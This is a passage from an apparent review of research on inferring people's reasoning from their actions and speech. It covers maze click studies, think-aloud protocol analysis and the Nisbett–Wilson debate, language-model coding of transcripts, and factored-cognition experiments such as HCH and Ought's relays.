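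Jain and colleagues also built the list from click sequences in this maze. They went through the sequences one at a time, adding a new strategy whenever none of the existing ones could account for a sequence. They continued until they had covered every participant, and labelled sequences with no apparent pattern as random. A good fit to the same data is therefore partly guaranteed. The list's performance in three other mazes is more impressive. In those mazes, the average click was between four and a half and a little over six times as likely under the best-fitting strategy as under random clicking.

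Jain and colleagues also tested the program on simulated players, whose strategies they knew, and found its inferences accurate. This shows that the clicks contain enough information to tell the listed strategies apart, but not that a real player's strategy is on the list.

He and Lieder designed a maze for which the best strategy was not on that list. Seeing the amount at a location cost 1 point near the start, 3 in the middle and 30 at the ends. Only one branch began with a gain, and it ended in two locations, one worth 50 points and the other −50. The best strategy was to find that branch, look at only one of its ends, and go to the other end if the first showed a loss. Of the 349 people included in the analysis, fewer than 1% used this strategy on the first trial and about 29% used it on the last of 120 trials.

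A researcher using the original list would have had to assign these people the closest listed strategy, which is to check every near location and then one end at random. He and Lieder also compared several models of how people learn in this maze. A model that learns to choose among the 79 listed strategies best described fewer than 1% of players, while models that gradually adjust the weights on features best described 61%. The missing strategy may not account for the whole difference, because the models also learn in different ways. Even the better models learned the missing strategy more slowly than people did.

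### Discovering and describing strategies automatically

Reading thousands of click sequences by hand is slow, and the results depend on what the reader notices. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2023), in *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, tried to automate the work with an algorithm called Human-Interpret.

The algorithm first groups similar click sequences and builds a policy that reproduces each group. It then looks for a short logical formula that describes the policy. For players who check the ends until they find the largest amount, the formula would be "not yet seen, and at an end, and the maximum has not appeared". Next, the algorithm turns the formula into a procedure containing an "until" and uses a dictionary to translate it into English. The result here is an instruction to click on unseen end locations until one of them shows a 48. The algorithm repeats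 this with different numbers of groups and keeps the set of strategies that best accounts for the data. The researchers run it ten times and select the final strategies by majority rule.

The algorithm found four strategies, compared with 79 on the hand-made list. These four covered about half of the cases that Skirzyński and colleagues considered relevant, because a few strategies account for much of what people do. The automatic descriptions were about as easy to understand as those the researchers wrote. The method recovers common strategies with far less work, but it would be poor at finding unusual ones.

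It doesn't remove the need for human judgement either, because someone has to write the vocabulary of terms such as "at an end" and "already seen". Skirzyński and colleagues recommend doing this by studying the task and the strategies that people are already thought to use. If the vocabulary is incomplete, the algorithm describes the behaviour that its terms fit most easily and may drop the rest. In one of their examples, an imagined player checks the three nearest locations and then clicks on several others. The algorithm describes the first part exactly, but describes the second only as stopping, or clicking at random for a while and then stopping. A reader can't tell whether the player clicked at random or had a reason that the vocabulary could not express.

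All of these results come from mazes that researchers built to expose planning. Kasumba, Barbour and Ho (2026), in *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces*, instead used records from PowerWash Simulator, a commercial video game in which people clean large objects and buildings. They wanted to predict whether a player would finish one area of a later level before starting the next or hop between areas. They had suitable records for 2,187 players, but left out the middle 30%, who did not clearly do either.

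A model given each player's movements during the first hour of two earlier levels predicted the later behaviour correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model that used only totals, such as how much the player had cleaned, was correct 53% of the time. The order of people's actions therefore contains some information about their habits that is missing from their results and carries over to a new task. But 65% is modest, and the habit predicted is one of movement. A player may hop between areas because of a plan, boredom or forgetting what is left to clean, and the model doesn't distinguish between these.

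### Inferring limits as well as goals

Outside the laboratory, there is usually no record of what a person looked at, so some researchers try to infer the limits on the person's thinking from their actions alone.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that a person runs a known planning procedure but stops it early. The budget is how long the procedure runs, such as how far ahead a chess player searches. The model predicts what the person would do under each possible budget, then infers the budget and the goal together from what they did. Jacob and colleagues applied it to routes through mazes, descriptions people gave a partner, and moves in human chess games. In all three, it matched or outperformed the usual noisy-choice model, which treats every mistake as noise. The inferred budgets were also related to skill and task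 difficulty. The budget model is more informative because it separates a player who searches a short way from one who searches far and slips. But a budget measures only how much a person thinks, so it doesn't distinguish players who search equally far but consider different moves.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what a person attends to. In their model, a driver first picks a set of objects to think about, then plans as if nothing else existed. Thinking about each object takes one unit of effort. Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Ignoring the parked car would reduce the effort by one unit without changing the plan, but ignoring the car in the passing lane for the same reduction could cause a crash. The model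 adds a personal bias to this calculation. For example, a driver from a warm place might tend to overlook ice. The researchers then look for the biases that make the observed driving most probable, allowing for every set of objects the driver might have been thinking about.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world, with 125 drives from each. It recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour provides little evidence of that bias. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes taken from real traffic, using about twelve minutes of driving from each.

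Banerjee and colleagues also found a case that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not handle. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then tried to explain the driving by assuming that the driver saw everything and liked ice. This explanation predicted noisier driving that sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also predicted that most drives would cross the same patch of ice, although the original driver crossed two patches about equally often. Adjusting the rewards therefore can't always make up for a wrong assumption about attention, though they chose the scene to show this.

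The traffic scenes were real, but each driver whose biases the method had to recover was a trained program that drove in the way the method assumes. The program's attention was also fixed at the start of each drive, whereas a human driver would presumably notice a child stepping into the road. The method also took the driver's rewards as known, which avoids the hardest part of the identifiability problem.

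### Turning behaviour into readable accounts

A list of weights or a bias of −10 towards ice is hard for most people to check, so some recent work tries to produce explanations that someone could read and correct.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers a short program from one to three demonstrations of a household task, so that a robot can do the same task in a new place. A model that takes in images and text proposes several programs, each a guess at the demonstrator's goals, the order of the steps and any constraints. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that guess were true, and the model uses the scores to revise the programs. Suppose the demonstrator keeps a mug upright while carrying it to a coaster. Most easy ways of moving the mug there would have let it tilt, so the upright mug is evidence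 for a program that includes this constraint. Similarly, a detour is evidence of a goal along the way only if a more direct route was available.

Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 tasks that involved moving shapes around a simulated table. They counted how often the inferred program led to the right result with new objects or layouts, and did the same for a version in which the model refined its own guesses without the planner's scores.

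| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with planner's scores | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 25 spatial tasks | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| 10 tasks with conditions, counting or complex filtering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

With a real robot arm and four longer tasks, the method found the right program for three of the four. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. The scores clearly helped, since without them the plans were correct 10% of the time after three demonstrations. Four tasks are too few to tell how widely the method would work.

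The resulting program is easy to inspect. If it wrongly requires the mug to go down before the spoon, someone can find that line and delete it. However, the program describes the demonstrator's goal, and the test is whether the robot achieves it too. Someone who tidies utensils into a pot in order of size may have compared them all first or picked up the biggest one left each time. Both methods fit the same program, and the difference doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds.

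It matters more when people want an AI system to decide as they would. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) argue that standard methods for learning people's preferences often miss the shortcuts people use to reach a decision. They derive a class of two-stage models from axioms based on psychological research. A model first processes each feature of an option with a rule learned from the person's choices, then combines the results with a fixed rule, such as the Bradley–Terry rule, which has the same form as the noisy-choice formula.

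Cousins and colleagues applied these models to choices about which patient should receive a kidney. A learned rule might ignore age differences below some threshold, and a doctor could read this rule and object to it. The models were at least as accurate as earlier models of such choices, which shows that a readable structure need not make predictions worse. The result is weaker evidence that people decide in these two stages, since a different process could lead to the same choices. Cousins and colleagues describe the models as realistic candidates for the underlying process.

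*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to explain people's choices in ordinary language. The data contain more than 14,000 choices between gambles. In one, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble that paid $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%, and about 71% took the gamble. The model had to write out its reasoning and then predict this percentage. Its main reward was 1 minus the size of its error, so a prediction of 61% would earn 0.9. Nobody graded the reasoning, and the model learned to write whatever helped it predict.

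Training reduced the model's typical error on new gambles from about 26 percentage points to about 12, which made it about as accurate as models trained to give the percentage without any reasoning. The method depended on starting with a capable model. A smaller one trained the same way did much worse and rarely compared the average payoffs of the two options.

The written reasoning affected the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning, without the final answer, its typical error fell from 26 points to about 15. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 26. This is good evidence that the text contains useful information, although some of the reasoning may have stated an estimate in words that the other model could copy. Twenty people, mostly researchers and graduate students, compared explanations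 from before and after training and preferred the later ones 61.5% of the time.

None of this shows that the people choosing between the gambles reasoned the way the text describes. The model predicts what share of a group will choose each option, and a share of 71% could come from people who all hesitate in the same way or from two groups who think differently. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that training probably brings out theories the model had already learned from earlier training text, rather than producing new ones.

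Zhu and colleagues also tested the model on choices whose true process was known. They replaced the human choices with artificial ones that followed a single rule, which was to favour the option with fewer possible outcomes and ignore the amounts and probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices to within about 3 percentage points on average. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but aversion to complexity rose only from about sixteenth to about sixth among the psychological mechanisms in those explanations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the prompt still asked the model to predict what people would choose. Although the model's predictions were accurate, much of its explanation concerned things that had played no part in the choices.

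## Studies of people thinking aloud

Clicks show which amounts a maze player looked at, but not how the player used them. Asking people to say their thoughts aloud while they work can show some of this. A player who says "forty-eight, that'll do" is telling the experimenter that they stopped clicking because the amount was good enough. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1920s about how much to trust such reports.

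### Turning speech into a model

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, made thinking aloud into a method for building models. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they treated problem solving as a search through possible states of knowledge. In one of their puzzles, each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the rest. Their analysis went roughly like this:

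1. They recorded someone talking through the puzzle and divided the transcript into short phrases.
2. They worked out which facts the person was using, such as the digit for a letter, and which operations led from one set of facts to the next.
3. They drew the person's path as a graph, including dead ends and returns to earlier states.
4. They wrote if-then rules that would produce the same path, and compared the results with the transcript line by line.

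Suppose the person says "five and five is ten, so T is zero, carry one". The operation is adding a column, and the new facts are T = 0 and a carry of 1. If the person then says "two Ls plus one, so R is odd", they have taken the carry into the next column. A rule such as "after finding a carry, work on the column it goes into" would produce this move. Someone who tried random digits for L would produce a different graph, and it would take different rules to describe their reasoning.

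Think-aloud recordings also informed the General Problem Solver, a program that compares its current state with a goal and looks for an operation that reduces the difference. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, reproduces part of a run on a logic problem. The program has reached "(P or Q) and R" and must get to "(Q or P) and R". The left-hand parts differ, so it applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", then stops because the expressions match. A psychologist can compare the program's list of goals with the transcript of a person working on the same problem to see where they differ.

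The work was so slow that the classic studies had only one or a few participants. Also, when a researcher writes rules to reproduce one person's transcript, the rules fit it partly because they were written to do so. The list of maze strategies in the click experiments has a similar problem.

### Can people report their own reasoning?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Some of their evidence came from a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room, and they typically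 found this solution within 45 seconds.

Maier then asked them how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. He had also given some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

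Nisbett and Wilson also ran experiments. In one, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, for example that their mothers used Tide.

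Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by applying general theories about what causes what. People will therefore be right when the real cause is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results show that these mistakes happen but not how common they are. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective, and argued that participants' ideas about what the experimenters expected could explain the pair's data.

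Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a model of how people produce reports. In this model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, and these are what the person can say aloud. Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of report:

- **Level 1:** The person voices a thought that is already in words, such as "carry the three".
- **Level 2:** The person puts another kind of thought into words, such as a mental picture of a swinging cord.
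- **Level 3:** The person has to do further thinking to produce the report, for example to explain a choice or to pick out only certain kinds of thought.

The first two levels should not change the course of the reasoning, although finding words may slow it down. Level 3 can change it, because the person has to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

The model also predicts what people will leave out. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will probably have 315 and then 765 in mind, and can say so. But an adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly from memory and has no intermediate steps to report. As people practice a longer procedure, they likewise come to have fewer intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon noted that chess grandmasters also tend to leave out what leads them straight to a move. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from experts, whose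 protocols may contain the least information about the steps they do best.

Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerned questions that people could not answer from memory. A shopper who picks the last pair of stockings may never have thought about its position. The effect of the word pairs appears only when researchers compare students who memorised them with students who did not, and no student saw that comparison. In Maier's cord problem, everyone who described more than one step to the solution also mentioned the hint, and those who left it out said that the solution had come to them in a single step.

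Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon less than it first appears. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is the same information that Ericsson and Simon placed in short-term memory. A protocol can capture much of the reasoning in a task like long multiplication, which consists mostly of such results. But it will miss the cause when reasoning depends on a cue the person never thinks about, as in the stockings study, and a person asked for reasons may give a false one.

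The wording and timing of the request therefore matter. Someone who says "I'm trying to get eight first" while working gives much better evidence of a subgoal than someone who later answers "yes" to "Did you use a subgoal?" and may be guessing. People's words can also match their actions closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is good evidence that they followed the rules they stated, though it doesn't show how they arrived at those rules.

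### Whether talking changes the reasoning

Even an accurate protocol would be of limited use if people reasoned differently when they talked. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) did a meta-analysis of 94 studies and found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour. But a combined result can hide effects on particular tasks, and some experimenters have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that require a sudden insight.

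In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared people who were asked to think aloud with people who were not as they played the Game of 24. Players get four numbers and have three minutes to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. On the same problems, the 640 people who thought aloud succeeded 49% of the time and the 60 others 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Those who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, about seven seconds longer than the others.

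The same problems were hard for both groups. The correlation between the groups' success rates was 0.79, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. This is reassuring, but the groups may still have searched for answers in different ways, which nobody can check directly because the quiet group left no transcripts.

### From recordings to search graphs

Newell had tried to automate the coding of protocols in 1971, with Donald Waterman, but the AI of the time was too limited. Wurgaft and colleagues used a speech-recognition program to transcribe their recordings and a language model to turn each transcript into a graph. Each node is the set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation or a subgoal. Suppose a player has 2, 3, 5 and 9:

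| The player says | The graph gains |
|---|---|
| "There has to be some multiplication here" | Nothing |
| "Nine plus five is fourteen" | A step from 2, 3, 5, 9 to 2, 3, 14 |
| "Plus two, sixteen" | A step to 3, 16 |
| "Times three, no, way too big" | A step to 48, a dead end |
| "What about three times eight?" | A subgoal, drawn backwards from 24 to 3, 8 |
| "Nine minus five is four" | A new step from 2, 3, 5, 9 to 2, 3, 4 |
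| "Times two is eight" | A step to 3, 8 |
| "So that's twenty-four" | A step to 24 |

The language model writes a short program that builds the graph, guided by ten examples from the researchers. Another program checks for errors, such as wrong arithmetic or the use of a number that is no longer available, and sends the work back for correction up to five times. The graph leaves out the first remark in the table because it is not an operation on particular numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues give this remark as an example of what their graphs can't express, although it may well explain why the player later thought of three times eight.

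Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand to measure accuracy. They calculated the distance between two graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of edges. Identical graphs have a distance of 0. The graph above has seven nodes and seven edges. If another coder left out the dead end at 48, the two graphs would differ by one node and one edge, a distance of 2/14, or 0.14.

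All seven language models that Wurgaft and colleagues tried agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the ranges overlapped a good deal and the researchers described the agreement as moderate. The best of the models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. It coded everything in under two hours for $74, whereas a person working at the researchers' pace would have needed 816 hours. But agreement between coders shows only that they read the words in the same way, not whether the player left something unsaid.

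About a fifth of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, even though the software prompted players to speak when they went quiet. Excluding these and others left 4,947 recordings from 541 people, so the results describe people who were willing and able to talk.

These recordings did show which operations players tried, which scores alone could not. Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues concluded that people often fail because an operation doesn't occur to them. This is plausible, but a player who silently considers division and rejects it leaves the same transcript as one who never thinks of it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively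 contains".

The choice of coder can also affect the findings. In Claude's graphs, players succeeded 65% of the time when they set one subgoal and 53% of the time when they set none. With two other language models as coders, the patterns involving subgoals were weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made many more errors, so Claude's result is probably better, but a study with only one coder would not have revealed the discrepancy. A different kind of graph would also be needed for other kinds of problem, such as the story and diagnosis problems in the 1,346 spoken traces that *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares with language models' reasoning.

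### Using speech to choose between models

Several models of a person can often explain the same choices. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tests whether speech helps to choose between them. In the study, 72 people reasoned aloud before each of 19 choices between risky options. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that predict choices from the amounts and probabilities on offer, and repeatedly tried to improve on the best one so far. The researchers ran this search ten times with the person's choices alone and ten times with their words as well, and kept the best program from each set. They left ten choices out of the prompt and used them to score the programs.

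Adding speech improved the score for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The search used the ten choices being scored to pick the best program, so the scores are not a fully independent test, but this was true both with and without speech.

Speech also changed the kind of program that came out best. Suppose someone must choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. Two of the classes of program that Xie and colleagues identified would handle this as follows:

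- An **explicit comparator** works out what each option is worth and acts on the difference. With simple averages, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 and the certain amount 30, so the program slightly favours the gamble.
- An **integrated utility** program first transforms the amounts or probabilities within each option, then combines them into a score. If the value of money grows with its square root, the gamble scores 0.8 × √40, or about 5.1, and the certain amount scores √30, or about 5.5. This program favours the certain $30.

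A third class uses rules, such as always avoiding an option that might pay nothing. For 69.4% of people, including speech changed the class of the best program. The main shift was away from explicit comparators, 57% of which became integrated utility programs. This makes sense if people say things their choices don't reveal, such as "forty isn't much better than thirty".

Xie and colleagues concluded that speech can identify mechanisms that are not recoverable from choices alone. The improved predictions support this to some extent, but the 69.4% is harder to interpret. A language model may write a different program each time, especially when it is given only nine choices, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often the class changes when they repeat the search without speech. The classes are also similar. Under the noisy-choice formula, only the difference between two scores matters,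 so an integrated utility program that uses this formula also chooses based on a difference. Xie and colleagues sorted programs by the structure of their calculations, but programs with different structures can make the same predictions.

### Reading decisions from how people talk

Speech also has a pace, and people hesitate or go round in circles. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, used these patterns in a factorized inverse decision model, which separates what people choose from how much effort they seem to need to carry out the choice. They studied 400 older adults taking a screening test for cognitive disorders. Each person told an assessor how to move a figure around a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish, then fetch something from the bakery and pay.

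A language model turned the instructions into moves on a grid. The researchers assigned each possible action a value Q based on how much it helped with the shopping. They then converted these values into probabilities with the noisy-choice formula, writing η in place of β. A person with a low η often takes a wrong turn or misses an item.

Four other numbers describe effort: how long the person speaks, how many characters the transcript contains, how many turns the conversation takes and how long the pauses last. Each is relative to the number of moves an instruction covers. For speaking time, the formula is

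log(expected time) = α + b × log(1 + n) + θ

where n is the number of moves, α and b are the same for everyone, and θ belongs to the individual. A θ of 0.69 means that the person takes twice as long as someone with a θ of 0 to describe the same number of moves. Two people can therefore take the same route and have very different profiles.

In simulations, the method recovered all five numbers with little confusion between them. It could also distinguish between paired simulated shoppers whose speech and movement totals were matched. These shoppers behaved as the model assumes, so the results from real people matter more. Kang and colleagues used the five numbers to distinguish people with a cognitive disorder from those without one. In a test on 68 people, the usual clinical score ranked an affected person above an unaffected one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the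 five numbers raised this to 71%, which is a useful improvement, though the group was small.

The model can also identify the steps that contribute to a low η. One participant with a major disorder walked past the meat section without buying the meat, and the model marked that move as unexpected. A clinician could and should check this against the recording, because the conversion from speech to moves is imperfect. In a manual check, 19 of 20 routes matched what the person had said. But the model's output doesn't show whether the person forgot the meat, misunderstood the task or meant to come back for it. The model takes the goal as given, and although it measures how much people say, it doesn't use any reasons they give.

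### Thoughts that people type during conversations

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people privately type their reasons for sending messages to a chatbot and their reactions to its replies while they chatted. Each participant chose two tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each. The paper and its project page report 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these thoughts, but the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 2,206 and 10,556 for the same number of participants.

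In one conversation, a user asked what looked like a routine question about preparing for a trip. The private notes showed that the user was nervous and had little experience of international travel. The chatbot replied with a standard checklist, which the user privately found generic and unsuited to a conference trip. In the next message, the user asked for a structured breakdown without complaining about the checklist.

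Language models were poor at guessing such thoughts. Jin and colleagues gave three leading models the conversation and had another model score their guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real thought and 3 means partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.9 for reasons and 2.5 for reactions. The models predicted the next message better when they were also given the users' notes, with the average similarity between predicted and actual messages rising from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100.

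The notes also helped with training. Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite the chatbot replies that had left users dissatisfied, using either the user's private reaction or the user's next message as a guide. They then trained a small model to prefer the rewrites to the originals. On a test of instruction following, the model trained with private reactions won 48.1% of comparisons, compared with 43.6% for the one trained with messages. Part of this difference may come from the number of examples, because the private reactions identified 1,000 unsatisfactory replies and the messages only 450.

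On Ericsson and Simon's scale, a user's stated reason for sending a message is a Level 3 report, so Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies: people may be making up a plausible cause. Better predictions don't remove this objection, because a note like "I need to sort out my visa" would help anyone guess the user's next question, whether or not it was why they sent the last one. A reaction such as "too generic" is closer to a current thought. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have thought differently because they knew they would have to write notes, and that the notes contain only what people were conscious of.

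Language models also sorted the thoughts into types and judged the guesses and predictions. If the judge and the guesser share assumptions about what users usually want, the judge might give too much credit to a plausible but wrong guess. In that case, the models understand users even less well than the scores indicate.

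## Experiments in splitting reasoning into small steps

Because recordings often leave out some of a person's steps, some researchers design the steps instead. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial for programmers, describes factored cognition as splitting a task into subtasks that should be mostly independent. A worker should be able to finish a subtask without knowing what the larger task is, unlike the members of an ordinary team building a car, who all know what they are building.

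### Christiano's recursive scheme

In January 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described an idealised version called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it a subquestion, a copy of Hugh in effect works on it and can consult further copies. The process ends only if the questions get simpler as they are passed down. If each copy passes on his question unchanged, the chain never ends and the question is never answered.

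If each person asks b subquestions and there are d levels, the number of people in the tree is

1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

A tree with ten levels and ten subquestions per person would need about 1.1 billion people. In one discussion of the scheme, a participant guessed that if each person worked for a day, such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. This would take about three million years of labour, so nobody can check the guess directly.

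Christiano's practical proposal replaces the copies with a model:

1. A person receives a question and writes subquestions.
2. The current model answers them.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model.

Each round in effect adds a level to the tree. The hope is that the model becomes more capable even though no person ever does more than split a question and combine some answers. This works only if hard questions can be split into easy ones.

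### One question through a tree

Suppose Ana asks whether it is cheaper for two people to drive or take the train for a return trip to a city 200 miles away. She knows that a return ticket costs £40, parking costs £30, petrol costs £6 a gallon and the car does 40 miles to the gallon.

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The whole question and all the prices | Asks Ben about petrol and Cara about tickets |
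| Ben | "What does petrol cost for 400 miles at 40 miles to the gallon and £6 a gallon?" | Asks Dev for the number of gallons, then answers £60 |
| Dev | "How many gallons does a car use in 400 miles at 40 miles to the gallon?" | Answers 10 |
| Cara | "What do two tickets at £40 cost?" | Answers £80 |

Ana adds the parking to Ben's £60, compares £90 with £80 and recommends the train. If Dev had answered 8, anyone who looked at his question and answer could have found the mistake without knowing about the trip.

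Now suppose Ana forgets the journey home and asks Ben about 200 miles. Dev correctly answers 5 gallons, Ben correctly answers £30, and Ana concludes that driving costs £60 and is cheaper. Someone who checks the work of Ben, Cara and Dev will find nothing wrong. They can find the error only by comparing the question Ana asked Ben with the original question. Small steps make mistakes inside a step easy to find, but somebody still has to check how the question was split.

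### A relay of programmers

Ought built a web application called Mosaic for trees of this kind, in which each user sees only one question. It also ran a looser experiment to explore how people split up work when the software doesn't force them to use a tree (Ought, 2018). *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports the results.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. One simple example is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to somebody who had not seen the problem. This continued until a player found the correct answer.

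The players started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain, of 41 people, failed at least partly because of a single faulty line of code, which wrongly marked the first digit of a number as unused. The line was still there when the chain reached the last player. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. On another problem, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

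One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that later players could tell which parts to skip.

Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. They concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient, but they ran no rigorous comparison. The result of four out of 40 is less bad than it sounds, because the players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than a single person might have needed. The 41-person chain is stronger evidence, because it used almost seven hours. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment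 showed little about factored cognition in general, since the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In another experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when no judge saw all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

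Judges who saw a claim with no evidence were no better than chance. With the two-layer arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining several judges' ratings after seeing the data. The same tuning gave 55% accuracy when judges saw no evidence, and two other settings for the two-layer arguments gave 59% and 55%. The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

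Requiring every step to pass helps explain why the method rejected so many true claims. If judges pass a sound step 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an argument with five sound steps passes only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Splitting an argument into more steps makes each step easier to judge but gives judges more chances to make a mistake.

Ought also studied why judges accepted false claims at one of the settings. In eight of the nine cases, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These did not show that the politics excited the reviewer, who was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not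 point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation could not show that something was absent.

Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle. Ought recommended rebuttals in the expert's own words, simpler steps and larger trees. These changes seem sensible, but Ought had not tried them, and its results could not show whether two layers were better than one.

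### Repairing a program step by step

Human workers are slow and inconsistent, so Ought moved on to language models. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a way to improve a program that makes many calls to a model:

1. Start with a simple split, such as finding the most relevant paragraph of a paper and then answering from it.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
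3. Score its answers.
4. Trace each wrong answer back to the step that caused it.
5. Improve that step, for instance by splitting it further or giving it more text, and run the program again.

For the fourth step, they built ICE, a tool that shows the input and output of every call. They applied the method to medical trials and papers about language processing, as part of Ought's work on its research assistant Elicit. In each case they compared the final program with a simpler one on papers held back for testing.

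| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Report how many participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The traces made the cause of the errors easy to find. In all 51 cases where the simple program wrongly reported that a paper did not say how well participants had kept to their treatment, the error came from the selection step, which had picked a paragraph without that information, and not from the answering step. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which showed them that the selection step was worth working on.

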